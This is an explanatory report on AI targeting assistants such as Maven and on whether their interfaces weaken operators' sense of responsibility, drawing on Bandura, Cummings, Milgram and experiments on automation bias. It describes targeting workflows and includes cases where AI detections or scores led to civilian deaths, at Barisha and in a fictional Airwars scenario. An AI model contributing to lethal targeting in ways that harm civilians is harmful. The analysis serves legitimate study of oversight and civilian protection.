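# Should AI targeting assistants counteract the moral distancing of their operators?

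## What is moral distancing, and what would counteracting it mean?

Moral distancing is any process that leads a person making a decision to give less weight to the people it affects. In war, it is much older than computers. Bomber crews over Germany in the 1940s, for example, flew too high to see anyone on the ground. It now involves software because armed forces find and choose many of their targets with decision-support systems, programs that gather, rank or recommend options while a person formally makes the decision. Here, an assistant is such a program, and an operator is anyone who acts on its output, from a drone crew to an approving commander.

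One prominent assistant is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. After a month the total was 13,000, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

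Assistants differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that militaries use assistants in several phases of targeting, but autonomous weapons only once a mission is under way.

### From detection to assessment

Targeting has roughly eight steps: detection, identification, nomination, an estimate of civilian harm, legal review, approval, the strike, and an assessment afterwards. Armed forces divide the work differently, and in practice the process loops back to earlier steps.

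Detection means noticing a possible target. In October 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's image-recognition software picked out a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. Shabibi (2026) reports the attack in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and adds that the US military rejected Barakat's claim. On a Maven screen today, a detection appears as a yellow box around something in the video, and that box may be how the operator first becomes aware of the people inside it.

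Identification settles who or what the thing is. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through from a group that tracks civilian casualties, illustrates how much an assistant can do at this step. A phone enters a disused community centre that an army is watching. Software intercepts a text message and translates part of it as "launching soon"; the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records match the phone to a thirty-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program that draws on his calls, posts and movements puts his likelihood of belonging to the enemy at seven out of ten, the threshold at which the system classifies a person as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it, and confirms. Airwars wrote the story to show such systems failing, but says advanced militaries already use the technology in it.

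Nomination adds the target to a list and gives it a priority. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes the traditional routine, in which a specialist called the "weaponeer" picks the weapon and the target database includes "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven can now propose and rank the available aircraft and other strike assets.

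The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Militaries used software for these estimates long before recent AI. A lawyer then advises, and a commander decides. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. There is less public evidence of an assistant's role in this step than in any other.

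The commander who approves a strike sees a summary that other people and several programs have compiled. Approval can also be the last human step. Janes, the defence publisher, gathered from Palantir's representatives in May 2026 that parts of the platform can run so that a human approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In Maven's public demonstrations, one user orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface. The assistant can also review damage reports, though militaries have traditionally put far more work into measuring effects on the enemy than on civilians.

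### Three rules of war

The standard text of the relevant law is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of the three rules that matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. A program that rates Christo a seven has largely settled whether he will be treated as a fighter or a civilian, whatever its makers call the score. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl describes a disabled civilian whom a system might flag as a threat because its training data did not cover the way that person walks.

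The rule of precautions applies throughout the targeting process. Article 57 of the protocol obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. This duty falls on planners as well as on the commander who approves the attack.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so the legal judgement depends partly on what an assistant shows or omits.

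### Where the distance comes from

Critics of remote and automated warfare tend to conflate six sources of moral distance: physical distance, the screen, language, division of labour, speed, and the machine's recommendation.

Physical distance and the screen are the easiest to confuse. Lee's *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the British crews who fly the Reaper drone, describes how physical and psychological distance grew together for ninety years, from fighter pilots who fired at 100 yards to cruise missiles with a range of more than 500 kilometres. The Reaper broke this link, because its crews sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire but, at the camera's highest resolution, see people about as closely as a First World War pilot saw the aircraft in front. A screen therefore does not in itself create psychological distance, and much depends on whether it shows weeks of video of one man's household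 or a yellow box.

Abstract language can both hide and protect the people an attack might harm. Slides from ISMLLW (2018), a society for the study of military law, include a sample target sheet that lists a serial number, a bomb type, the desired effect "neutralize", and the entry "CDE: 5 (D:250, N:12)". CDE 5 is the level at which planners estimate casualties, and D and N seem to stand for day and night, since the sheet permits only a night-time attack. If that reading is right, the entry reduces as many as 250 potential casualties to a few characters, but it is presumably also why the planner ruled out a daytime attack.

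When the work is divided, the analyst who confirms Christo's score may never see the blast estimate, and the person who makes the estimate may never read Christo's messages. An assistant can reduce this division of labour. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. People in the smaller team have fewer colleagues to share responsibility with, but they rely on software for much more of the work.

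Speed removes the time in which operators might reconsider. Although the three minutes were fictional, the thousand targets in a day were real. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Finally, the recommendation changes the analyst's question from whether the raw evidence shows that Christo is a fighter to whether there is reason to overrule the seven. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, makes the analyst less likely to do so. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated process that lets users distance themselves from the harm they cause. Of the six sources of distancing, designers control the screen,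 the wording and the recommendation, while staffing and tempo are mostly up to commanders.

### Eight ways to switch off self-censure

Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura developed a theory of how decent people come to do harm. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argues that people refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that this self-censure works only when something activates it. Moral disengagement is the set of mental mechanisms, eight by Bandura's count, that keep it inactive. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, applies them to drones and groups them by whether they act on the conduct, the person's own agency, the outcome, or the victim. An interface could plausibly strengthen or weaken each mechanism.

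Three of the mechanisms act on the conduct itself. *Moral justification* presents the harm as serving a worthy end. A target page that opens with the attacks a man has supposedly planned, and has no space for reasons to doubt them, supplies the justification before the operator has judged anything. *Euphemistic labelling* gives the conduct a milder name. Bandura's examples from the American drone programme include "baseball card" for the file that puts a suspect on a watchlist and "jackpot" for a successful strike. Designers face the same choice of words whenever they label a button. *Advantageous comparison* sets the act beside something worse. Software that ranks four ways of hitting a house by expected deaths makes the least deadly one look merciful, especially if leaving the house alone is not on the list.

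Two more mechanisms weaken a person's sense of agency. In *displacement of responsibility*, the decision seems to belong to some authority. A score with "confirm" and "reject" underneath it lets the analyst feel that the system has already decided. In *diffusion of responsibility*, several people share the decision and none of them feels responsible for it. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of the condemned at 126 executions and said, "I never pulled the trigger." A display that confines each operator to one step, without naming who is responsible for the others, makes it easy for operators to make a similar claim.

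*Disregard or distortion of consequences* affects how people see the outcome of an action. An assessment form can cause this without anybody lying if it has a field for "target destroyed" but none for harm to bystanders.

The last two change how the operator sees the victim. *Dehumanisation* strips people of human qualities. In the Airwars story, the software classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait, and the analyst thinks of them that way from then on. *Attribution of blame* treats victims as the cause of their own suffering. A map would do this if it marked everyone still in a district after a warning as having chosen to stay.

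Researchers dispute how well this describes real targeting staff. Much of Bandura's experimental evidence comes from the laboratory, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which people complied less with orders to hurt someone as the victim's pain became more evident. Bandura conceded that information on drone pilots' attitudes was lacking, and Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, answered that the British crews were if anything too immersed in what they saw. Still, Bandura reports that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they cannot see the harm they do, while personal responsibility and a humanised victim together restrain them powerfully. A display that addresses only one mechanism may therefore have little effect.

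### The proposal

Moral salience is how strongly the morally relevant facts of a case stand out to the person deciding. The proposal is that an assistant should raise it by showing details about the people affected, showing uncertainty, and presenting expected civilian harm so that the operator takes it in.

In Christo's case, the page would give particulars beyond his score of seven, including what the army knows about his life and about the other people behind the dozens of visits to the building each day. It would show uncertainty by stating that a program had translated the message from a dialect the analyst doesn't speak, and how often people with a score of seven had turned out to be fighters. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match such frequencies, and the analyst has no idea whether this one is. The approval screen itself would show the estimate of expected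 harm in terms of residents and children at that hour instead of a code, and the commander could not approve without dealing with it.

Showing operators particulars mainly counteracts dehumanisation. Showing them uncertainty mainly counteracts the displacement of responsibility onto the machine, and showing them the harm estimate mainly counteracts disregard of consequences. The proposal does little to address the other five mechanisms.

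A definition of moral distancing also needs a baseline. If distancing leads an operator to give people less weight, that could mean less than the operator would give them face to face, or less than the law requires. These can differ. A soldier face to face with one family might give it more weight than several families, out of sight, whom an enemy rocket crew is about to hit. Restoring the weight that distance took away would then also restore a bias toward people the soldier can see.

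Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy AI targeting assistants primarily to maximise efficiency, which means generating as many high-value targets as possible. Vendors may now see a market for civilian protection too, since Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a company focused on it.

### Three aims that come apart

Someone who favours such a design may want better-informed decisions, fewer civilian deaths, or operators who feel responsible for what they do. A design could achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

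Better information does not guarantee fewer deaths. It may clear a strike that a more ignorant commander would have refused out of caution. Volume matters too. Suppose an assistant improves decisions so much that the average strike kills half as many civilians, and also makes ten times as many strikes possible. If commanders use all of that capacity, civilian deaths rise fivefold. (The tenfold figure is CSIS's for Maven, while the halving is made up for the sake of the sum.)

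The number of deaths can fall without anyone feeling more responsible. A headquarters rule against daytime attacks on a certain building, or software that blocks every target on a no-strike list, spares people whether or not the operator thinks about them.

Operators can also feel responsible without either of the other results. More concern would not have told the commander at Barisha who was in the vehicle. A British Reaper pilot whom Lee quotes had detailed knowledge of a target, after weeks of watching him eat, drive to the mosque and play with his children. The strike still went ahead, and may well have been lawful, and the pilot then saw the family receive the body. Replying to Lee in *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) argues that disengagement also allows soldiers to do the killing their country has asked of them and "still live in peace with themselves". An assistant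 that removed this protection without changing any decisions would leave the same people dead and increase the operators' risk of moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that comes from violating one's own moral beliefs.

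## Do screens and machine recommendations weaken an operator's sense of responsibility?

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings argued that screens and machine recommendations weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. She based her argument on other people's findings rather than an experiment of her own, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

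### The moral buffer

The first step is automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 by having people watch gauges during a tracking task with help from an automated aid. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, although there were signs that the aid was wrong and they could have checked. That figure counts everyone who made at least one such error, so it doesn't support her conclusion that participants almost always followed wrong instructions.

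Cummings argues that users feel less responsible for what happens when the machine seems to be in charge, but her support for this is thin. She quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's worry that users may feel the machine is in complete control, and she cites interviews in which 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She also mentions airline pilots who ask of their flight software, "Why did it do that?" People clearly talk about machines as if they were agents, but interviews with students who have harmed nobody can't settle whether people who talk this way feel less responsible for their own acts.

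She also draws an analogy with social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it. People might treat a computer as another member of the group and shift responsibility onto it as they would onto colleagues. She advises designers to involve as few people as possible in each decision. But if she is right about the computer, replacing colleagues with software achieves little.

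The last factor is distance from the victim. Together, these factors create a moral buffer. Cummings distinguishes this buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement because the buffer lies outside the person and makes disengagement easier.

Cummings's best example comes from intensive care. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, and the medical view is that it predicts well for groups of patients but not for individuals. But staff come to trust a system that keeps being right, and may follow its score by default when overworked. A doctor can then feel that the computer made the decision to turn off life support. She describes how this could happen but gives no evidence that it has.

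The other example is a planning tool for missile strikes that used a cheerful cartoon dog to represent its help feature. Cummings thought such an innocuous picture could make planners feel detached from the deaths they were planning. She considered the objection that planners were already under enough stress, and answered that making the task seem fun was the wrong way to relieve it. She may be right, but she had no comparison between planners who saw the dog and planners who didn't.

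In a 2000 study that Cummings cites, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran flight simulations in which participants had to justify their strategies and results. The prospect of having to explain themselves reduced errors of both kinds and improved overall performance. An interface can't create that prospect alone, and Cummings expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies.

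Too little trust in a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The controllers had to work out the rate in their heads or on paper during combat, and they believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the same disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. It says the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Both accounts can be true, in which case more deference to the machine would have saved the passengers.

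### Milgram's percentages

Cummings cites Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s as evidence of the effect of distance. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the learner knew this. Cummings writes that 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the learner, and 35% refused when they could not.

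The 70% figure comes from a different condition, in which the volunteer had to hold the learner's hand in place for the shock. Miller (2014) lists the share of volunteers who refused to go on to the end at all four levels of closeness: 34% when the learner was in another room, 37.5% when the volunteer could also hear him protest, 60% when the two were in the same room, and 70% when the volunteer had to hold his hand in place. *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, in a Macmillan psychology textbook, matches the first three figures to within a point. Having the victim in view therefore raised refusals by about 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in Cummings.

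Even that figure may not apply to someone watching on a screen, such as a drone operator, who sees the victim without being there. Volunteers who could see the learner were also in the room with him, and none of the four conditions separates the effect of seeing him from the effect of being in the same room.

Another row in the Macmillan table covers a situation closer to that of most targeting staff. When volunteers were not directly responsible for giving the shock, 92.5% carried on to the end, compared with 62.5% in the standard version. This 30-point gap is larger than the one between volunteers who only heard the learner and those who shared a room with him. Judging by these numbers, dividing up the work matters at least as much as distance.

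Comparisons between Milgram's conditions are all shaky, because he ran the conditions separately and at different times. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb adds that the conditions at issue involved only men (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024). His team designed a single experiment to test whether physical distance explains the differences in obedience at all.

Milgram also measured obedience to an experimenter who was present and insisted that the volunteer continue. Cummings writes about users she calls "decision makers with authority". Her argument holds only if the computer has the kind of authority over these users that the experimenter had over the volunteers, and Milgram's data can't show that it does.

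### Grossman's curve and the ladybirds

Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, extended the idea to war. In *On Killing* (1995) he drew resistance to killing as a curve that falls with distance, from hand-to-hand fighting, where it is highest, to rifles and then to bomber crews and artillery. According to Cummings, Grossman reports virtually no refusals to fire at long range and a significant number at close range. He also describes "mechanical" distance, which comes from looking at people through video screens and thermal sights, and calls the result "Nintendo warfare".

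Grossman's curve illustrates an idea, and its axes run from close to far and from low to high, without numbers. Factors other than distance could explain the lack of refusals at the far end, since the members of a bomber crew work in view of each other and can hardly leave. Grossman's broader case for a natural resistance to killing also relies on the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons. Historians have since found little evidence that Marshall collected data to support this figure. The concept of mechanical distance treats the screen as another barrier, although the screen lets a Reaper crew see the person up close.

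Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of remoteness by having participants operate a machine that they believed, falsely, was killing ladybirds. Those in the same room as the insects killed fewer than those who operated the machine remotely, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Among the remote group, believing the machine was in another state rather than another room made no significant difference, whereas Grossman's curve would predict more killing from the greater distance. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance, and described their study as the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing. It is unknown how far the findings apply to killing people.

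### Asking people, and timing them

Refusals and dead insects are measures of behaviour. Psychologists have two main ways to test whether a machine changes how responsible people feel. The simpler one is to ask participants to rate how responsible they felt for a decision, for example from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

The other method measures the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, without mentioning responsibility. It relies on intentional binding, the tendency of people to perceive the time between an act and its effect as shorter when they act on purpose than when they are passive. The experimenter has someone press a key, plays a tone a fraction of a second later, and asks how long the gap was. If the real gap was 500 milliseconds and the person guesses 380, the score is 120. A higher score is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

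Researchers like this method because participants can't easily adjust their answers to look good, as they can with ratings. Its weakness is that people don't feel morally responsible for causing a tone, so any conclusion about moral responsibility has to be inferred from how much they underestimate a half-second delay. Earlier studies had already found that time estimates and ratings can disagree.

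### Cadets at a simulated drone console

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) used both methods with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators. Their radar display was a grid of 2,500 squares, on which each grey square stood for a group of ten allied soldiers and a white square stood for an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but had a 10% to 50% chance of also killing any allies nearby, depending on how close they were.

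In the hard cases, the better choice depends on how many allies an attack would kill on average. If 20 allies each face a 40% risk of being killed, the average is eight deaths, and holding fire is better. If ten allies each face a 30% risk, the average is three, and attacking is better.

Each cadet worked with three levels of help. The basic version only marked the danger zone around the enemy. The second added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. The third instead recommended "yes" or "no", based on which choice had the lower expected losses, without showing the calculation.

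Average felt responsibility was 84 with the basic version, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both 72 and 59 were significantly lower than 84, but the difference between them was just short of statistical significance. The effect was large, with the level of help accounting for about 36% of the variation in the ratings after stable differences between cadets were excluded.

The cadets' behaviour hardly changed with the level of help. They attacked in 54% of the hard cases, with no significant difference between levels. Across all trials, they chose the option with the lower expected losses 94.1% of the time with basic help, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant. Assistance had no significant effect on the timing measure either.

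The risk scale result is a problem for the proposal that assistants display expected harm. The scale made no recommendation, yet it lowered felt responsibility by 12 points and did not improve decisions. However, it was a coloured gauge that gave no information about the outcome, and the people at risk were fellow soldiers shown as grey squares. Salatino and colleagues suspect that the display was too schematic for participants to imagine what they were deciding.

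In a further experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the team had cadets do a similar task without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. This time the advice influenced decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets felt less responsible with either AI than without one. If this holds up, users also share the decision with an assistant that recommends restraint, so even software built to protect civilians would weaken their sense of responsibility.

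In the pilot, the timing measure showed a weaker sense of agency in hard cases than in easy ones, but in the later study it showed a stronger one. The later result is more reliable because the pilot had a programming flaw that may have spread the real time gaps unevenly across the types of case. The flaw does not affect the pilot's comparison between levels of help, because every level had the same mix of gaps.

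In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues then added time pressure. Their 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack in scenarios that included civilians and infrastructure, and saw a picture of the outcome before rating their responsibility. The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with the longer deadline and 71 with the shorter one. The researchers report no effect of AI or time pressure on how often participants attacked, though they had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI and decide differently as a result. But in a study they cite by Tatasciore and Loft, people who had 12 seconds instead of 25 to judge automated advice about unmanned vehicles caught fewer of its errors.

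A drop of six points is much smaller than the pilot's 25. One possible reason is that participants in the pilot reported how responsible they felt once, at the end of each block of 45 trials, while those in the later experiment did so after every decision, with the outcome fresh in mind. People may find it easier to give the machine some of the credit or blame for a whole block than for a decision they have just made.

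### When only one option is left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied a larger group in a setting without weapons. They recruited 274 participants online, and each watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Whenever the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the participant had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen listed six actions, but software had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine rounds, the available actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

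People with a single option felt much less responsible than everyone else. The number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, by a standard conversion of the test result. But felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Software could cut the options from six to two without any detectable loss of felt responsibility.

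The participants with one option also felt, correctly, that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Most philosophers hold that moral responsibility requires both some understanding of the situation and some causal contribution to the outcome, and a person with only one option has little of either. Feeling less responsible can therefore be an accurate judgment of how little control the person had, rather than a failure of conscience. These participants did not hold the software's developer more responsible to make up for feeling less responsible themselves.

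Only the single-option group chose better than the others, but it was also the only group with a weaker sense of responsibility.

Participants could also reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone, and they chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions. In targeting, rejecting every action means calling off the strike, which may be the right thing to do. A screen with one proposed strike and a "reject" button is therefore closer to the two-option condition than to the one-option condition, provided the operator has the time and the standing to press "reject".

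### Following a bad adviser

People can follow a machine's advice without feeling any less responsible, so deference has to be measured separately. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reported the most alarming figures on deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave an opinion, which was random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

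When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Across these disagreements, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. These figures imply that participants whose initial identification was correct abandoned it a little over half the time in the first experiment and about 70% of the time in the second.

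Whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen made no difference to participants' decisions, and humanlike behaviour mattered only slightly. How intelligent they thought the robot was mattered more. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given that belief, changing their minds was sensible. Their failing was to misjudge the robot, which is different from giving up moral responsibility for the decision, and Holbrook and colleagues did not measure how responsible participants felt. Participants also showed some sign of moral caution, since they were less willing to reverse a judgement that the targets were civilians.

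An Australian study suggests otherwise. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), trainee officers acted as gunners protecting comrades with a remote weapon. They watched film of an approaching stranger who took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none. In the first round, with 54 participants and clear film, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers then blurred the film and recruited 27 more people, with the same result.

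The study found no significant difference, but it was too small to show that labels don't matter. In one set of blurred clips, the statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that 17-point gap was not significant. It would also be strange if wrong labels improved decisions. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, whereas Holbrook's participants never found out who had been right.

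The labels also failed to prevent a serious error. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. When a person in military clothing held it and the label on the screen was wrong, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 32% in the clear film and 20% in the blurred film. By these estimates, most participants would have shot someone for holding a camera. In the clear film, the model's estimates showed no improvement with a correct label.

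Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

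Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the model's estimates are 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the trials in the main comparison. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they acknowledge that some of it may simply be confidence in one's first answer.

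They suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage. It might, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't for everything that leads a person to West Point. Cummings mentions that Skitka's 1999 experiment cast doubt on whether training reduces automation bias.

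Holbrook's results probably differ from the others because the participants couldn't check the machine's recommendation. They had only a fading memory of what they had briefly seen, whereas the Australians could see the stranger's hands and the West Point cadets had a guide to wing shapes. The analyst who gives Christo three minutes in the Airwars story from the previous section is closer to Holbrook's participants, because the analyst can't tell by looking at a seven whether it should have been a four.

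Reliable systems could make this worse, because operators are less likely to check an assistant that has been right many times in a row. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Cummings feared this effect with APACHE.

### Why the measures disagree

Across these experiments, felt responsibility fell whether attack rates stayed the same, decisions changed, or performance improved. These results are compatible because the measures capture different things.

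Advice changes a decision when it differs from what the person would have done anyway. A cadet who already meant to attack and then sees "yes" will still attack, but can now feel that someone else agreed, so the cadet's responsibility rating drops without any change in the decision. But a participant who trusts the robot's vision may follow its advice every time and still feel fully responsible for firing the missile.

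The timing measure is closely tied to the physical act. In the Belgian pilot, the cadets pressed the same keys and heard the same tone whatever help they had, so it isn't surprising that assistance didn't change their time estimates. In a 2012 flight simulator study, Berberian and colleagues did find that the sense of agency weakened as automation increased, and Salatino and colleagues suggest that their own levels of help may have been too similar for this measure to detect a difference. Ratings, by contrast, are judgements people form afterwards about who contributed what, and an adviser is one more contributor to consider.

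### When advice shifts responsibility

Participants felt less responsible in all three Belgian experiments when a machine advised them, but in the delivery-drone study only when the software left them no choice. One possible explanation for both results is that responsibility seems to drop when the machine weighs the options for people, by adding up the risk or giving an answer, but not when it removes bad options and leaves people to weigh the rest. This is a guess from four experiments, and nobody has tested it directly. A design based on it would automatically rule out prohibited strikes but would not rank the permitted ones.

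The drop is also partial. Even at the lowest average in the Belgian pilot, 59 on a scale that goes down to −100, participants felt mostly responsible. The drop may also have little to do with machines, since a human adviser's agreement might reduce a cadet's sense of responsibility just as much as an AI's. None of the experiments that measured responsibility compared the two. Kahn and colleagues did compare them for decisions, and the cadets changed their answers about equally often for either adviser, 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human.

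A moral buffer can cause deaths only if feeling less responsible leads operators to make worse decisions, and this is the weakest part of Cummings's argument. Salatino and colleagues predicted in their pilot that cadets would attack more as they felt less responsible, but found no significant increase, and the time-pressure experiment also showed no effect of AI on attacks. Decisions did change in the experiment with the aggressive and conservative AIs, but the AIs' advice alone could explain that. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* offers the closest support, though it didn't involve weapons. It found that people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person, and that those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Some people may therefore involve an AI because they want a moral buffer, and the same wish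 may explain their selfish choice.

Military operators mostly don't choose whether to use an assistant, and all the military participants in these experiments were cadets or officers doing simulated tasks, who knew that nobody would die. Interviews with real drone crews provide a different kind of evidence. The experiments do support a warning about screens that give a single recommendation on grounds the operator can't check. With such screens, people have deferred to a bad adviser, and people have felt less responsible for the result, but no experiment has yet shown both effects in the same people.

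## Are drone operators emotionally distant from the people they watch and strike?

Most drone crews who have talked to researchers do not seem emotionally distant from the people they strike. Many describe particular strikes in painful detail, and a small minority become ill. But nearly all of this research covers crews of the Predator and the Reaper, armed drones that can film the same person for hours. These crews see far more of the people below than most users of a targeting assistant will, so their closeness is poor evidence of how distant an officer working from a list of targets would feel.

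### Reactions to a first kill

For *Distance in War* (2015), Joseph Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, questioned more than 100 Predator and Reaper drone crew members who had killed by remote control. All of them rejected the common charge that crews experience killing as a video game. About 94% described an emotional, social or cognitive response to their first kill. Nearly three-quarters described an emotional response, and about a third had negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had mixed feelings about the same strike, most often satisfaction at protecting troops on the ground and regret at taking a life.

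The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because pride counts as a psychological response. About two-thirds of the crew members reported no negative emotion after a first kill, which could mean that they felt distant or simply that they believed the strike was right. Several interviewees plainly resented the comparison to video games, and their interviewer was a fellow airman, both of which may have affected their answers. Campo also notes that without comparable data on other fighters, he can't tell whether drone crews are less affected than snipers or the pilots of manned aircraft. His interviews rule out complete detachment, but they don't measure how distant crews are.

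Some rare evidence about decisions comes from 22 people who told Campo about a time when someone had directed them to strike and something "did not feel right" about the target or its surroundings. They looked again, formed their own picture of the situation, and recommended or demanded an alternative to an immediate strike. All 22 believed that unintended deaths or damage would otherwise have been nearly certain. Nobody checked this, and people remember the mistakes they prevented better than the doubts they ignored. But questioning a strike this way is close to what supporters of the proposal want from an operator, and these crews could do it because they had their own view of the ground.

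About 4% of the interviewees were so averse to killing that they took steps to avoid it. Half of them told their superiors, but the other half kept quiet about it, so their commanders would not have known anything was wrong.

The strongest emotions in Campo's interviews concerned the safety of friendly troops, whom the crews had often never met or spoken to. Video and radio can therefore bring a crew emotionally closer to one side of a fight than to the other. Concern for a patrol under fire gives a crew a reason to shoot sooner, and a display that heightened emotion in general could increase that concern as easily as concern for bystanders.

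### The distance paradox

Reaper crews are far away but see people up close, which Lee calls the "distance paradox". He draws on 90 interviews with members of the British Reaper community and on time spent with the Royal Air Force's two Reaper squadrons between July 2016 and February 2018. He points out that Second World War bomber crews could deny to themselves that they were trying to kill anyone in particular, but Reaper crews can't, because much of their work is making sure that one identified person dies.

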